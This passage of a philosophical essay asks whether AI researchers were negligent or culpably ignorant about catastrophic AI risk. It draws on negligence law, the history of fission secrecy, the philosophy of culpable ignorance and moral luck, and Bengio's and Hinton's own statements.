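$1 million ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 10 million

If the probability of harm is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $10 million and publishing is careless. At 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is $100,000 and the researcher may go ahead.

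With stakes this high, the result depends almost entirely on P. A mistake about the burden of delay might change B by a factor of 10, whereas honest estimates of P could differ by a factor of a million. The cricket club could estimate P by counting the balls that had gone over its fence, but an AI researcher had no past events to count. A critic of the paper can choose 1 in a million, a defender can choose 1 in 100 million, and no evidence available in 1986 would have shown which of them was right.

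P has to be the amount of risk that the precaution would remove, because a precaution that changes nothing isn't worth paying for. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing the disaster, and that delaying one paper by six months would reduce this by only one in a billion. The expected benefit of the delay is $10,000, far less than its cost of $1 million. Multiplying the whole 10% by $10 trillion would wrongly imply that the researcher should have paid up to $1 trillion to delay his paper. The delay would remove hardly any risk if someone else was about to publish the same method, and might even increase it if that person worked for a less careful laboratory.

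B has to include everything that people lose by waiting. If the method would have improved things like medical scans and translation, and a year's delay would have cost the public $10 billion in such benefits, the threshold rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. Many critics of AI research leave these benefits out because they are thinking about the disaster. Researchers are tempted instead to count every benefit that anyone might get from their work, including those that would have arrived a few months later anyway.

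It is not clear what to put for L either. Ten trillion dollars is much too low for human extinction. If we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, the loss is $8 quadrillion and the threshold falls to 1 in 8 billion. At that threshold, almost any action would count as negligent. A researcher might be negligent for publishing a paper, because it might contribute to a catastrophe, and also for waiting, because it might help somebody prevent one.

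Lord Reid's judgment about the oil offers a sensible way to keep people from inventing a tiny probability, multiplying it by an enormous loss and demanding that everyone stop work. Before weighing the cost of a precaution, he asked whether the risk was real, meaning that a reasonable person would not dismiss it as far-fetched. This test doesn't settle the argument about AI, because most researchers in 1990 would have called loss of control far-fetched, and their critics dispute that they were entitled to do so.

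Lord Reid also weighed costs only when the risk was small. A researcher who believes that his field has a 10% chance of killing everyone is more like a cricket club that expects to hit people regularly, so he can't defend himself by saying that stopping would be expensive. He would have to argue that his own work doesn't add to the danger, or that it reduces it.

### Scientists and the discovery of fission

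The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. Some scientists would say they are exempt because their job is to find things out and other people decide how to use the results. Douglas replies that somebody has to consider the consequences of research. If scientists won't do it, they will have to let outsiders supervise their decisions in the laboratory, which most would hate. She holds scientists responsible only for what their peers could reasonably have foreseen at the time.

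John Forge reaches a similar conclusion in *The Responsible Scientist* (2008). He argues that scientists can be responsible for results they did not intend, including some they failed to foresee but should have, and that this can apply to pure research as well as weapons work. Both philosophers draw on nuclear physics, where the evidence about a terrible danger changed unusually fast.

James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Without neutrons there would be no atomic bomb, but nobody could reasonably have expected Chadwick to foresee one. The following year Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. If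 each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the process might grow into an explosion. Within weeks physicists in several countries were trying to count the neutrons.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised in 1933 that a chain reaction might be possible, before anyone knew which element would sustain it. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After the discovery of fission, he urged other physicists not to publish their measurements, in case Nazi Germany used them to build a bomb. Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi was reluctant because he thought there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

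In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway. In April it reported about 3.5 new neutrons per split, a figure that was too high but more than enough to suggest a chain reaction was possible. Within days two groups of German scientists wrote to their government about the military uses of uranium. The Americans, who had been holding back their own results, saw no point in continuing and published too.

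By Douglas's standard, Joliot-Curie should have thought about the bomb, and he knew about it from Szilard's letter. Whether he was negligent depends on how much danger his silence would have removed. At least two groups in New York had similar results, and secrecy achieves little if any one of a dozen laboratories can publish the result. Still, keeping a result out of print can sometimes slow a rival down. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, and they relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference Fermi's silence made.

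Szilard's own conduct shows how hard it is to know which precaution to take. In the summer of 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to start work on nuclear weapons before Germany succeeded. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner compares the Manhattan Project scientists with today's AI researchers. He says the nuclear scientists understood the risks better than anyone but lacked the power to impose limits. This is true of most of them once the project was under way, but in early 1939 a few dozen people could still have chosen not to publish.

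Deep learning researchers had no test like the one available to physicists after the discovery of fission in December 1938. Physicists knew that a chain reaction might be possible if each fission released more than one neutron, and they could count the neutrons in a few weeks. Hinton's ImageNet result of 2012 showed that large networks could recognise objects, but not how close anyone was to losing control of a machine. Perhaps he should have shortened his long timelines afterwards, but he had no measurement that contradicted them.

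### The typical researcher and the ideal one

What a reasonable researcher would have foreseen often depends on whether people imagine a typical member of the profession or an ideal one.

English courts have come close to using the typical professional as the standard in medical cases. In August 1954 a London hospital gave John Bolam electric shock treatment without drugs to relax his muscles, and the convulsions fractured both his hips. Some doctors used the drugs and others thought them too risky. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The jury found for the hospital.

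If we judge AI researchers in the same way, nearly all of them are innocent. In the 1980s and 1990s hardly anyone in machine learning spent time on the danger of losing control, so a researcher who ignored it was behaving like his responsible colleagues. But this standard excuses carelessness whenever the whole profession is careless, which Hand refused to do for the tugboat owners. AI researchers also differed from the doctors, who had compared the two ways of giving shock treatment and disagreed about them, because most AI researchers hadn't examined the danger.

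Using an ideal researcher as the standard causes the opposite problem. A researcher who reads everything, has no ambition and never gets tired would foresee whatever anyone at the time managed to foresee. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested, in a German chemistry journal that any nuclear scientist could read, that Fermi might have broken uranium nuclei into large pieces. Hahn and Strassmann produced the evidence four years later. An ideal physicist might have taken her seriously, and Tesauro might have said that fission was foreseeable from then on. But Noddack had done no experiment, and nobody could have tested every unsupported idea in the journals. We remember hers because it turned out to be right. An ideal standard therefore brings back hindsight bias, because we blame people for missing a prediction that we picked out only after it proved correct.

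A later medical case, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), points to a better standard. The House of Lords held that a court may reject a professional opinion, even a common one, if it has no logical basis. We can likewise judge typical researchers' reasons for ignoring a danger without expecting them to have reached the right conclusion. Researchers in 1995 had decent evidence that human-level AI was many decades away, since neural networks could do very little, but they had no such evidence that very intelligent machines would obviously be kind. Those who assumed that other people would solve the problem in time should at least have noticed that almost nobody was working on it.

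This standard is fairer because we can assess an argument from 1995 without relying on what happened in 2023. It is still imperfect, since most researchers never wrote down their reasons, and their later explanations may be self-serving. It also supports a less sweeping verdict than either side of the AI debate would like. In 1995, "it is a long way off" was a fair reason to keep working on neural networks, but a poor reason for an entire profession to spend nothing on preparing for their success.

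The reasonable-person standard also depends on the job. The law expects a surgeon to know more about surgery than a passer-by does, and people who know more than their colleagues must use what they know. If Szilard had published his idea for a chain reaction in 1934, he couldn't have defended himself by saying that an ordinary physicist would have seen no harm in it. Legg stated the danger himself in 2011, so he can't defend himself by pointing to colleagues who had never thought about it.

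In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane applies similar reasoning to companies that make AI systems today. Ordinary people can't predict what these systems will do, because they expect the systems to behave like humans. The companies could learn a good deal by testing, but they have little incentive to do it. Rane therefore argues that responsibility should depend on whether each party acted responsibly given what it knew about the system's tendencies. This is a reasonable demand to make of a company that has a finished system to test, but nobody could have made it in 1986, because no amount of testing on the small networks of that time would have revealed what today's enormous ones might do.

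### Moral blame and legal liability

Menlove may have been too foolish to understand the danger of damp hay. The judges didn't need to know whether he was, because someone had to bear the cost of the cottages and it seemed fairer to make the man who built the haystack pay. Moral blame requires more, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested asking two questions about a careless person: whether he failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal abilities would have taken, and whether he could have taken them, given his own abilities. If he couldn't, it may be fair to make him pay for the damage but not to blame him morally.

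AI pioneers can't reasonably claim that they lacked the intelligence to foresee the risks. They might say that they were never trained to think about social consequences, or that anyone who raised such worries in the 1990s risked looking like a crank. These excuses reduce the blame but don't remove it, because a tenured professor could have put up with looking a little odd.

In law, early researchers seem to have little to fear. No reported case appears to hold a scientist liable merely for publishing a general method. The nearest cases involve something more specific:

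- Two mushroom hunters in the United States relied on an encyclopedia, ate the wrong mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because ideas in a book are not a product and publishers have no duty to check them.
- In *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The manual gave detailed instructions, and the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help criminals.
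- An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 over reassuring statements before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed more than 300 people. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. The charges concerned advice about a particular danger in a particular town.

A paper on backpropagation is much more general than any of these. It gives no instructions for harming anyone, and thousands of people have to add their own work before it contributes to a dangerous system. In *Roe*, Denning said that an intervening act can break the chain of causation if nobody could reasonably have expected it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that present-day AI makes the chain even harder to trace, because a system may carry out steps that neither its maker nor its user chose. It proposes that courts examine how a system pursues goals, what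 it predicts and what safety measures its makers built in, to divide fault among developers, those who adapt or deploy the system, and users. The proposal is for people who handle a working system, and it has no obvious place for someone who wrote a paper 40 years ago.

Having caused harm only indirectly is a weaker moral excuse than it may seem. In the first oil case, the Privy Council said it would be wrong for someone to escape liability for indirect damage if he could reasonably have foreseen the events that led to it. A researcher who could foresee that an army would turn his method into a weapon can't excuse himself just because the army built the weapon.

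Courts also need an injury before they can act. If an engineer carelessly lets oil into a harbour and it drifts out to sea without catching fire, he owes the wharf's owners nothing for fire damage, though he was just as careless as an engineer whose oil burns. The absence of judgments against AI researchers is therefore very weak evidence of whether they were careless.

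## Blame for ignoring published warnings

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen to help it breathe, and the oxygen damages the baby's eyes. A recent issue of his medical journal had described this danger, but he hadn't read it. He is doing his best for the baby when he turns on the oxygen, so if he is at fault, it seems to be for not reading the journal earlier.

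Critics of early AI researchers can argue in the same way. They only have to show that other people had published warnings and that a researcher ought to have looked into them, even if he didn't know his work was dangerous. Philosophers call it "culpable ignorance" when someone doesn't know something because of an earlier fault of this kind.

### The unread journal and the injured baby

Smith calls the doctor's failure to read the journal a "benighting act", because it leaves him in the dark. Giving the oxygen is a separate, unwitting act. Most people would agree that he may be to blame for not reading. Smith describes three possible answers to whether he is also to blame for injuring the baby. Liberals think his ignorance excuses the injury completely, so he is to blame only for not reading. Moderates think it excuses him in part, and conservatives think it doesn't excuse him at all.

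Two doctors who skip the same journal issue to go fishing illustrate the puzzle. One treats a premature baby the next morning, while the other sees none until he has caught up on his reading. They made the same choice for the same reasons, so if the first doctor is more to blame, it is only because of which patients came in. Smith concluded in 1983 that Conservatives and Moderates must accept that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. She now thinks that even this doesn't fully support their views, and that they have no good argument left.

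The problem also arises when people aren't ignorant. A lifeguard who sprains her ankle in a reckless game the night before may be unable to reach a drowning swimmer. She knows what is happening and does everything she still can, but her earlier fault seems to count against what she does now.

If Liberals are right, two AI researchers who ignored the same warning in 1990 are equally to blame, even if one developed a method that today's AI depends on and the other spent his career on a method that went nowhere. Each would be to blame only for neglecting some reading, and Hinton would have no more to apologise for than hundreds of forgotten colleagues. Anyone who thinks the famous pioneers deserve special blame for their ignorance has to argue that blame depends partly on how their work turned out.

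Smith's doctor also knows, when he puts the journal aside, that his ignorance could harm a patient. A researcher who saw no reason to read about the dangers of AI didn't knowingly take such a risk, so critics who blame him need a broader account of when people ought to have known better.

### What we can expect people to find out

FitzPatrick blames people for ignorance that comes from vices such as laziness and incuriosity. In his reply to the regress argument, he asks what we could reasonably have expected a person to do to remedy their ignorance, given their abilities and opportunities.

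FitzPatrick holds that to be blamed, a person must at least know, in a general way, that beliefs need checking. Mr. Potter, the ruthless banker in his example, meets this condition. As a businessman, Potter would never rely on a single firm with a financial stake for his interest rate forecasts, but he takes his moral opinions from rich friends who profit from them.

AI researchers know the value of checking even better than bankers do. They test a network on examples it hasn't seen, because a network can do well on its training examples just by memorising them. If a researcher would reject a paper for leaving out this test but trusts his own laboratory's opinion that its work is harmless, he is applying a standard he knows to be too low.

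FitzPatrick also describes people we shouldn't blame. Some grew up under extreme indoctrination, some live in times or places where the relevant knowledge isn't reasonably available, and others face moral or factual questions that are hard enough for careful people to disagree about. Another example is a doctor who ought to have known what the journal said but isn't at fault, because a nurse accidentally threw it away before the doctor saw it. AI researchers' best defence is that the factual questions were hard, since careful people still disagree about loss of control.

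George Sher, another American philosopher, goes further than FitzPatrick and blames some people who did nothing wrong earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. The pick-up usually takes a few minutes, but this time she gets caught up in a long dispute about a punishment and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Alessandra loves the dog, and leaving it for a few minutes wasn't wrong. Sher still thinks she is to blame, because she had all the information she needed and could have remembered. She forgot because of her devotion to her children and her anxiety about conflict, which are part of who she is.

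Many philosophers think this is too harsh. Levy objects that Alessandra's forgetting the dog is no evidence of whether she cares. It is also unclear what "could have remembered" means. If she would remember the dog on only two out of a hundred such afternoons, it seems generous to say that she had the ability and failed to use it.

Sher's theory is about recognizing what your existing evidence shows, not about looking for more. In *Negligence and Culpable Ignorance* (2009), a blog post, the philosopher Richard Chappell draws a similar line between people who failed to inquire earlier and people who fail to appreciate evidence they have now. He thinks the second group really should have known better, because "we owe it to each other to be more careful than that." A researcher who never opened a book about the dangers of AI resembles Smith's doctor, while one who read such a book and carried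 on as before is more like Alessandra.

### Weizenbaum and the artificial intelligentsia

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, in the 1960s. It used simple tricks to imitate a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed when people began to confide in it. Powell (2023) recounts in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that Weizenbaum condemned AI researchers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) for failing to question their effect on humanity, and called them the "artificial intelligentsia".

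Weizenbaum's clearest example was speech recognition. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) defended his book against a harsh review by McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Weizenbaum said the Defense Department, the main sponsor of the research, saw the project as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield". He also believed governments would use the technology to listen in on people. The New York Times had reported in August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting cables and telexes and using computers to sort through them. Weizenbaum thought telephone calls had escaped only because computers could not yet recognise speech.

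This is a strong charge because the danger was easy to discover. Researchers knew who was paying them and could read about the surveillance in a newspaper. Weizenbaum said that some of them are "often wrong and sometimes behave irresponsibly", especially when they address the public. He didn't think they were wicked, a word he kept for people like Hitler and Himmler.

Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to give up some research altogether. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, describes two kinds of project that Weizenbaum thought they should reject. The first kind, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, would disgust any civilised person. The second kind, such as speech recognition, would have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Weizenbaum thus saw the difficulty of foreseeing harm as a reason to stop, whereas most researchers treat it as an excuse.

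Downes rightly finds this part of the argument weak. Printing and vaccination also had irreversible effects that nobody could entirely foresee, so the second test would rule out much research that we are glad to have. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews has the reply "Sorry Joe, AI is out there" to Weizenbaum's example. Speech recognition is now common on phones, but that doesn't prove Weizenbaum wrong about surveillance.

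Weizenbaum had little patience with researchers who mentioned the risks and then moved on. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he mocked the typical essay on computers, which listed benefits and then added a routine "on the other hand" about privacy and unemployment. Powell's research supports his suspicion. She argues that AI researchers were being disingenuous when they said at a conference that year that it was "too early" to speculate about social effects, and that they did so partly because they feared for their funding.

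In 1986, the year of Hinton's paper on backpropagation, Weizenbaum gave a talk called "Not Without Us", which a blogger excerpted in *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022). He complained that researchers spoke of computers that understand, see and decide, and described their actual work in terms that turned it into "harmless, innocent, lovely fairy tales". If he was right, researchers could miss a danger without avoiding published warnings, because their everyday language concealed what the work was for.

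Joseph Weizenbaum's warnings were mostly about war, surveillance and the use of computers for jobs he thought people should do, such as psychotherapy. He saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become, but he was not chiefly worried that one would escape human control. A researcher who read him carefully would have learned much more about misuse than about extinction.

### Why Bengio looked the other way

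Bengio made the most detailed admission by an AI pioneer in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. The BBC had reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio replied that he had never said so and explained his actual view.

For most of his career, which began in 1986, he hadn't considered that people could use his research for harm as well as good. He wrote that he now believed he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore this. He judged himself less harshly on loss of control, saying he had not paid enough attention to it.

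Bengio can't say that nobody warned him, because he read and evaluated *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, before it came out in 2019. Russell argues that AI systems more capable than people could be disastrous if their goals differ from ours. Bengio understood the argument but kept believing that AI research was on a good course, "somehow looking the other way" about catastrophe.

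He had reasons at the time. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory performed too poorly to seem dangerous. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed that human-level AI would be quite different from existing systems, which would make it hard to design safety measures in advance. He had addressed some other dangers of AI by helping to write the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018 and supporting a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

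He changed his mind because of ChatGPT. At first he looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. He now thought, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. ChatGPT gave him new evidence about how soon this problem might matter, but he could have discovered four years earlier, in 2019, that nobody had solved it.

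Bengio thinks researchers failed to take the warnings seriously partly for emotional reasons. They want to believe that their work does good, and it is painful to think that it might be terribly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or find "comfort in reassuring arguments". This is plausible, but he wrote it after changing his mind and may be judging his former self too harshly. His belief that the danger was distant had some basis in fact, because AI systems at the time were poor at reasoning.

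An interview listed by CEO Interviews includes a segment on his regret about not speaking up earlier in his career. Keeping quiet is a different failing from ignorance, because it requires having noticed the danger. He remarked in The Korea Times that people like him had expected a loss of control "for a long time". If we take that literally, his silence is harder to excuse than his ignorance.

### People who would rather not know

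In the 13th century, Thomas Aquinas distinguished between people who fail to learn what they should because something else tempts them away, and people who choose not to know so that they will have an excuse. He called the second kind of ignorance "affected ignorance". FitzPatrick notes that even Rosen would not excuse it.

Smith's doctor may have left the journal unread because he preferred fishing. He would be much more to blame if he had heard that it contained bad news about oxygen and hidden it in a drawer so that he could carry on with a profitable treatment. Bengio falls somewhere between these two cases. He read the book rather than avoiding it, but by his own account he was inclined to accept arguments that let him keep working.

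Such cases are difficult to tell apart from outside. One useful sign is whether someone examines welcome and unwelcome claims with equal care. If a researcher spends a week checking a rival's result but dismisses a warning about his own field in five minutes, lack of time probably doesn't fully explain the dismissal.

Rane points out that AI companies have little incentive to test their systems, since a company that discovers a danger may have to admit it, fix it or pay for it. She calls this the foreseeability paradox, because the people best placed to foresee the harm gain the least from trying.

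The law can make this better or worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's system has a dangerous defect, and testing for it would cost $1 million. The defect would cost $50 million to fix and would do $200 million of harm if nobody fixed it.

- Testing, and fixing the defect if there is one, costs the company $1 million + 20% × $50 million = $11 million on average.
- If companies pay only for defects they knew about, a company that doesn't test pays nothing.
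- If companies also pay for defects that a test would have found, not testing costs 20% × $200 million = $40 million on average.

The first rule rewards ignorance, and the second makes the test easy to meet. Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaves unpredictably unless its makers can produce evidence to the contrary, such as published studies of its behaviour and tests by independent experts. Companies would then have to look for dangers to defend themselves. The largest companies publish safety results with their new models, so Rane exaggerates when she says that the makers of the main closed systems reveal no testing. But these companies generally choose which tests to run and how much to report.

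Early AI researchers had weaker incentives to remain ignorant. A professor in 1986 had no product to protect and no lawsuit to fear, although he was unlikely to win a grant by saying that his field was dangerous. Such an incentive is a reason to check a researcher's explanation more carefully, but it doesn't prove that he acted on it or justify assuming that he is lying.

### What looking would have had to reveal

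Researchers can reasonably object that nobody has time to read everything. Smith's doctor neglected a journal in his own speciality, published partly to inform doctors of such dangers. Neural network researchers in 1986 had no such journal, and warnings about computers were scattered among philosophy, fiction and politics. The European court's test of whether knowledge was accessible is too demanding for an individual, who can be blamed for missing a warning only if he also had some reason to think it concerned him.

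A researcher's own ambitions can be a reason to study the long-term consequences of AI. Researchers who hoped to build a machine as intelligent as a person should at some point have wondered what would happen next, while those who wanted a network to read the numbers on cheques had little cause to study the future of humanity. Bengio now urges his colleagues to ask "what if we succeed?" He could have begun on that question in an afternoon in any year of his career.

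A researcher who reads a warning doesn't have to agree with it, but he does have to answer its argument. If he read Weizenbaum and decided that speech recognition would help disabled people more than it would help spies, he did what these critics ask, even if he was mistaken. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy kept attributing the book to "new left" politics, which has no bearing on whether governments would listen to telephone calls. Bengio's estimate that human-level AI was far away was a much better answer to Russell, but his expectation of large benefits in the meantime didn't address Russell's argument, which was about what would happen once it arrived.

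The hardest objection is that a diligent search in 1986 might have found nothing useful. In the history behind Smith's example, oxygen treatment blinded about 10,000 premature babies in the 1940s and early 1950s. For most of that time, no journal could have warned their doctors, because nobody knew the cause. On Neonatology on the Web, William Silverman, an American specialist in newborn babies, writes that the profession doesn't deserve blame for failing to foresee this unknown effect, but he criticises it for not allowing for unexpected effects. Doctors could have compared babies who received different amounts of oxygen before they made the treatment routine. When American hospitals ran such a trial in 1953 and 1954, they had a clear answer within about a year.

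Even a correct warning can lead people to do the wrong thing. Doctors responded to the trial by giving babies much less oxygen. In 1973 Kenneth Cross, a British physiologist, estimated that about 16 babies had died for every one whose sight this had saved.

To blame an AI researcher for a harm because he didn't look, critics therefore have to show that looking would have revealed:

- a danger to which his own kind of research might contribute, and not just that computers can be dangerous;
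- evidence or arguments good enough to worry a fair-minded reader;
- something he could have done about it at a reasonable cost;
- a realistic chance that doing it would have reduced the danger.

If a search would have revealed none of these things, a researcher who didn't search may still have been careless, but his carelessness made no difference.

Even for 1986, critics can show that Weizenbaum had explained the danger of military use and surveillance, that newspapers had reported on it, and that researchers could turn down military money. Hinton moved from the United States to Canada in 1987 partly because he did not want to depend on military funding. It is less clear that such refusals reduced the danger, since the Defense Department could find other researchers.

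The case for blaming a researcher in 1986 for ignoring warnings about loss of control is weak. He could have found serious people who thought that very intelligent machines might be dangerous, but they couldn't tell him which research would lead to such machines or how to make that research safer. He could have talked about the problem and encouraged others to study it, which would have taken little effort and might have helped a little.

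By 2019 a researcher could find much more published about the problem. Russell's book described it in terms that specialists could use and proposed research that might help solve it. In 2023 Bengio signed a public letter calling for caution and started to study AI safety seriously. He could have done the same in 2019. Nobody can say how much difference four more years of warnings from a Turing Award winner would have made. But Bengio had read and understood the warning, so the evidence against him is stronger than the evidence against anyone who merely failed to read it.

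## Whether bad outcomes increase blame

If one of Smith's two doctors is more to blame because only he had a premature baby to treat, luck has added to his blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams named this "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, which was paired with one by Thomas Nagel. If outcomes do affect blame, AI researchers can't settle what they are to blame for just by showing what was foreseeable when they did the work.

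Suppose that in 2015 two researchers, Ruth and Simon, each publish a new method for imitating human voices. They have the same evidence, which suggests that the two methods are equally likely to help criminals. Neither bothered to ask a security expert for advice before publishing, though both could have. Later a software company picks Ruth's method for a free app, more or less by chance, and fraudsters use the app to rob thousands of pensioners. Nobody ever uses Simon's method. Is Ruth more to blame than Simon?

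### Nagel's puzzle

Most people accept that we can blame someone only for what was under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop being angry with her. It follows that two people deserve the same blame if they differ only in things that neither controlled, so Ruth is no more to blame than Simon.

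In practice we often judge people differently for the same conduct when the outcomes differ. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If nothing makes him brake suddenly, he has only a little to reproach himself for. If a child runs out and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for her death, although his negligence is the same. The law likewise punishes attempted murder less than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the bullet's path.

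Nagel suggests that blame for negligence is roughly the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. If the fault is zero, so is the blame, however terrible the result. A driver with perfect brakes who kills a child will feel awful but has nothing to reproach himself for. By this reasoning Ruth is more to blame than Simon, but only because she was careless to begin with. If they had both taken proper advice, neither would be to blame. The formula can't be exactly right, because it gives Simon no blame for carelessness that did no harm, whereas Nagel thinks a careless driver who hits no one deserves a little.

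Nagel's view that bad outcomes increase blame differs from hindsight bias, because he doesn't claim that those outcomes were easier to predict. He imagines a parent who has left a baby in the bath with the water running. As she runs upstairs, she already knows that if the baby has drowned she has done something awful, and that if it hasn't she has merely been careless. Anyone could have made a similar judgment about Ruth on the day she published. A critic of the AI pioneers could therefore grant that human extinction seemed very unlikely in 1986 and still hold that any carelessness on their part would be much worse if it led to extinction.

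Nagel argues that outcomes matter even more when people take a great gamble. In 1825 the Decembrists, Russian army officers, led their troops in a revolt against the tsar. They would be heroes if they had succeeded, but because they failed, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. Nagel adds that some acts are so risky that no result could make them all right. Critics who think building superintelligent AI is one of those acts can condemn it without waiting to see how it turns out.

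Nagel names three other kinds of luck. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations that people face. A man who led a harmless life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. Constitutive luck is luck in a person's temperament and abilities, and causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what people do, which raises the problem of free will. Nagel argues that if we refuse to blame people for anything that depends on luck, we can't blame them for anything, because even their intentions depend on things they didn't choose. He thinks that in a sense this problem has no solution.

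### The lorry driver and the painter

In Williams's essay, which Information Philosopher reprints, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger would be horrified, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams calls agent-regret. He wishes he had done something differently and may try to make amends. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by saying it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

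Williams's other main example is loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin. This Gauguin cares about his family but leaves them to paint in Tahiti, without knowing whether he has enough talent. Williams argues that only success can justify his choice, and that no moral rule could have justified it in advance. A rule that let people leave if they were convinced of their own genius would reward self-delusion. If the rule required a reasonable conviction instead, it is hard to see how Gauguin could get one, and Williams doubts that consulting professors of art would help.

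It also matters how Gauguin fails. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, he will never know whether he was right to go. He is proved wrong only if he does paint and turns out to be no good. Even if he succeeds, his family can justly complain.

Hinton's career resembles Gauguin's gamble in one way: only success could show that he had been right about neural networks when so many people doubted them. But unlike Gauguin, who risked failure, the AI pioneers have to worry because they succeeded. If they only wanted to build intelligent machines, a catastrophe wouldn't count as a failure of their project. If they wanted machines that improve people's lives, a machine that escaped human control would be a failure of the work itself, like Gauguin turning out to be a bad painter. A war that destroyed every data centre would be more like Gauguin being injured on the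 way to Tahiti.

Gauguin also knew exactly who would suffer, while AI researchers exposed billions of strangers to a risk. In a closer example from Williams's essay, a trustee has no right to gamble with money held for children, even if the children would get all the winnings, and winning doesn't remove the objection. Critics who think AI researchers gambled with everyone's future should prefer this comparison, because it implies that a good outcome would not clear the researchers of blame.

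Philosophers also disagree about whether Gauguin's success justifies him. Nagel objects that if success gives Gauguin no way to justify himself to other people, his feeling of having been right need not be moral. In *Gauguin's lucky escape*, Lang (2018) considers six interpretations of Gauguin's justification and finds problems with all of them. In the most promising one, success changes Gauguin's outlook so that, all things considered, he no longer regrets leaving. Lang replies that an outlook can also change for the worse. A Gauguin who painted nothing of value, but came to feel that the attempt was worthwhile, would seem to be justified too.

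This is a reason to be careful with what successful scientists say about their own careers. A researcher with a Nobel Prize looks back from a life that his research made possible. If he doesn't regret the research, that is weak evidence that he was right to do it.

### Regret without guilt

Agent-regret might seem to describe Hinton exactly, since he expresses regret but denies any guilt. His remark that he would do the same again in the same circumstances is consistent with agent-regret. Williams describes people who decide carefully and still get a bad result. They wish, in one sense, that they had acted otherwise, but they stand by their reasoning.

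Hinton has also said that somebody else would have done the work anyway, which fits less well. A friend might say this kind of thing to comfort the lorry driver, but Williams would be uneasy if the driver said it himself.

Williams distinguishes agent-regret from a more detached attitude by asking whether the person would stop feeling uneasy on learning that an insurance company had paid the victims. If so, the person sees the harm as a cost that somebody had to cover. We could similarly ask whether an AI pioneer would be just as content if someone else gave the warnings and did the safety research. The pioneers' actions since 2023 don't answer this. Bengio may have founded LawZero out of agent-regret, but an expert who had contributed nothing to AI might have felt bound to do the same.

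Calling a pioneer's feeling agent-regret doesn't show that he is innocent either. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as distress about the bad results of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible. Under that definition, anyone who says that Hinton feels agent-regret is assuming that he wasn't at fault, which his critics dispute. Williams applies the term more widely, to deliberate choices as well as accidents, so a pioneer could feel it whether or not he had been careless.

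The lorry driver's accident is also over, while the worst that people fear from AI has not happened. A pioneer who regrets adding to that danger is more like a driver who discovers halfway down a hill that his brakes are bad. That driver may well feel regret, but avoiding a crash is more urgent.

### Equal blame for equal carelessness

Michael Zimmerman thinks that one person can be responsible for more than another without being more blameworthy. In his view, Ruth is responsible for publishing carelessly and for the frauds that followed, while Simon is responsible only for the careless publishing, but they are equally blameworthy.

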